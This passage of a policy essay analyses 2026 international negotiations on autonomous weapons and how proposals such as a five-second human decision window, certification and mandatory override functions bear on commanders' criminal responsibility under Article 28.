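In the final week, delegates argued about whether a human must be able to intervene while the weapon is running. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records one proposed edit under which humans would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Of the proposals in that debate, this one came closest to guaranteeing a commander the power to prevent a crime after launch.

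Singapore objected that the edit seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It cited air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because the older order could lead readers to expect ongoing control over the system. In its view, people can exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Another United Nations transcript shows that, hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control or creating a new legal standard.

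The ICRC took a middle position, telling the meeting that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself but does require humans to control its effects in a specific attack. This makes sense as a rule for protecting civilians, since a weapon confined to an empty stretch of sea may need no override. But it leaves a gap for command responsibility. A commander can control the effects by approving a lawful area her operator has chosen, but if the operator secretly changes the area before launch, she can prevent the harm only if she has power over the weapon in flight.

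Delegates also disagreed about the word "can", which by then appeared in two of the draft's measures, including the one on types of target. The ICRC read it as a minimum requirement that users be able to do these things, even if they do not always do them. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and Canada said it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Under the ICRC's reading, states would have to give their commanders a certain material ability, while under Canada's they could choose which abilities to provide.

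In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a petrol station becomes a military objective only through its use, location or purpose. The ICRC argued that a target that is always military is much less likely to be a protected civilian object by the time the weapon strikes. Such a rule would therefore make a commander's decision at launch more reliable. It would also have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whatever the attackers believed about its customers.

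### What the review conference decided

Before the November conference, Peru's ambassador, who chaired the CCW committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. In the same month, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) presents the resolution as evidence of broad support for international controls.

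The conference works by consensus, so the majority had to keep making concessions. In Løvold's account of the last night, the proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". The text still included "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning, but by half past three those words had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". States will therefore keep discussing an instrument, and any one of them can prevent it from becoming binding. The draft measures on deactivation and limits of use do not yet oblige any state to give its commanders the means to prevent harm.

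Many states support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had earlier counted over 70 that accepted the expert group's elements as a basis for negotiations. Brazil had spoken for 42 of them in September 2025. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Panama ties human control directly to criminal liability, because courts must be able to determine who is responsible if an autonomous weapon is involved in a war crime.

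The United States replies that humanitarian law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore them, and that humans remain accountable anyway. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and would let each state decide what form human control takes. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty. China's position is less clear. It told the preparatory meeting that it supports the continued development of rules within the Convention and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate.

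The United States claims that humans remain accountable, and they do still have duties, but they cannot always be convicted. Under Article 28, a commander whose army gave her no means of stopping a weapon may not be liable for failing to stop it, while a commander in a better-equipped army may be liable for the same failure. "Good faith" would not remove that difference, since a commander with excellent judgment may still have no way to act on it. The American argument about enemies is stronger, because a working radio link can reveal a crew's position, and a state that ignores the rule would avoid that risk.

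### A minimum of five seconds

ARI proposes a more definite rule for the United States, under which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. ARI wants fully autonomous attacks to be exceptions that must be justified for a particular mission.

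The earlier munition example gives an idea of what five seconds would achieve. Suppose the munition must circle for five seconds after choosing its target, with the choice visible on the crew's screen. If the crew's reaction times stay the same, its chances of aborting in time are roughly these:

| Speed and who decides | No minimum window | Five extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres per second, commander | 55% | 92% |
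| 40 metres per second, operator | 92% | over 99% |
| 100 metres per second, commander | under 1% | 5% |
| 100 metres per second, operator | 5% | 35% |

For the slower munition, the window helps as much as letting the operator abort without asking permission, since each gains five seconds. For the faster one, attempts to abort still fail about two times in three even with both measures. If a gun fires as soon as the window closes and its bullets arrive almost at once, the crew has only five seconds to abort. An operator acting alone takes 14.5 seconds on average, and the crew would succeed less than one time in a hundred.

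The number of seconds means little until the law also specifies when they start and what the operator can see. ARI says only that the operator needs a few seconds to avoid becoming a rubber stamp. The analysts who approved Lavender's recommendations reportedly spent about four times as long on each one and still checked very little. A window also doesn't help if the communications link is down, unless the weapon must wait for a reply.

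The exception for defensive systems is hard to avoid, because a ship's crew could die if its guns waited five seconds for permission. But the exception would probably cover Patriot, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, so the minimum would not apply in the kind of case that best shows why it is needed. A narrower exception could apply only during an attack that leaves no time to wait for permission, and require the slower mode in quiet periods. This might have made a real difference in Iraq, where coalition flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, although crews would have to switch modes reliably under stress.

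A commander who signs the waiver gives up a means of prevention, knowingly and on a recorded date. If she had been warned that the operator meant to attack civilians, the waiver would be strong evidence that she could have prevented the crime and chose not to. Without such a warning, signing it would not make her liable, just as the commander who had her drones' antennas removed is not liable for that alone. Congress could add a separate offence of granting a waiver recklessly, but ARI's summary of its proposal does not include one.

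ARI pairs the window with certification before the government awards a contract. Suppliers would have to document a system's tests, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. Certification may help commanders more often than the window, because it would give them the information they need to refuse a launch and it also works for weapons without a radio link.

### Command responsibility as a standard for design

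Miller proposes defining "meaningful human control" through command responsibility. Designers would then set the minimum by asking whether the weapon leaves someone able to do what the law expects of a responsible superior, not by choosing a number of seconds. For the truck-hunting weapon, that might mean the commander can see and restrict the search area before launch, someone other than the operator can stop an unlawful attack, and investigators can find out from the logs who did what.

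This standard has a clear advantage over a fixed window because it can require an override for a munition that circles over a town but accept a tight perimeter for a gun at sea. It also directs attention to the chain of command, since an operator acting in bad faith can defeat any safeguard that he alone controls.

The doctrine does not specify what equipment a commander must have, so designers have no standard to copy. Courts examine what power a commander had and acquit her if she had none. A weapon that nobody can stop does not violate Article 28. Effective control also requires only the ability to prevent *or* punish, so a commander who can court-martial her operator has effective control over him even if his weapon has no off switch. A designer who took that definition literally could conclude that commanders do not need a way to stop the weapon.

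The proposal therefore also needs the premise that states ought to equip commanders to prevent crimes, not merely to punish them. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I gives this premise some support, because it obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches, and it would be odd to impose that duty while buying weapons that make it impossible to fulfil. But this is an argument about what states should do, and most states would say that a commander who can refuse to authorise the launch already has a means of prevention.

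"Meaningful human control" is not yet a legal standard, and the expert group settled on different wording. A court could use Miller's approach to interpret a future treaty or a national regulation that contained the phrase, but it could not use the approach today to convict a commander for accepting a badly designed weapon.

### Whether a mandatory override is fair to the commander

A commander who sees her operator attacking refugees can stop the attack if she has a working override, and it is fair to punish her if she chooses not to. A court judging a commander who had no override can only examine what she did before launch, when she may have known nothing about the attack. Requiring overrides would also stop armies from buying weapons that nobody can recall and then arguing that their officers were powerless to intervene.

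A law that requires an override may make commanders much easier to convict while protecting civilians only slightly, because the override may rarely work. Suppose the law requires an abort function, and the army buys the cheapest one, which works one time in ten under the jamming at the front. A commander learns that her operator has launched a weapon at refugees, but she assumes the abort will fail and does not try it. If a court requires only that her omission increased the risk, it could convict her of failing to prevent the killings. Without an abort function, she would not have been liable for failing to use one.

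She is not a very sympathetic defendant, though, because she knew of a crime and did not try a measure that had no downside. The other elements of command responsibility must still be met, so an override would not make a commander liable at the ICC for an operator's honest mistake that neither of them noticed.

The risk of unfair blame is greater outside the criminal courts. A disciplinary board, like the one that recommended a reprimand for Patriot's tactical director, does not have to apply the Čelebići test, and neither does a minister answering journalists. Officials who chose an inadequate radio could point to the abort button as proof that they did their part, and the captain could be blamed as the last person to have touched it.

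A mandate would be fairer if it set a performance standard for stopping the weapon instead of only requiring a stop button. It could require ordinary crews to stop the weapon within a stated time in nine out of ten drills, under the jamming expected in combat. The weapon would record whether its communications link was working, and a named official would certify the drill results. A commander could then show that a failure was not her fault, and investigators would know to examine the official's decision next. A weapon that could not meet the standard would need tighter limits on where and when anyone could launch it.

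Even a reliable override affects a commander's decision to launch. If her crew can abort an attack, she has the kind of less disruptive measure that the Bemba appeal judgment allows. That may give her a good reason to use a weapon near a road when she would otherwise have had to keep it away. If the override then fails for a reason she could not have foreseen, she has a defence she would otherwise have lacked, and people on the road have faced a danger that a stricter limit on deployment would have prevented.
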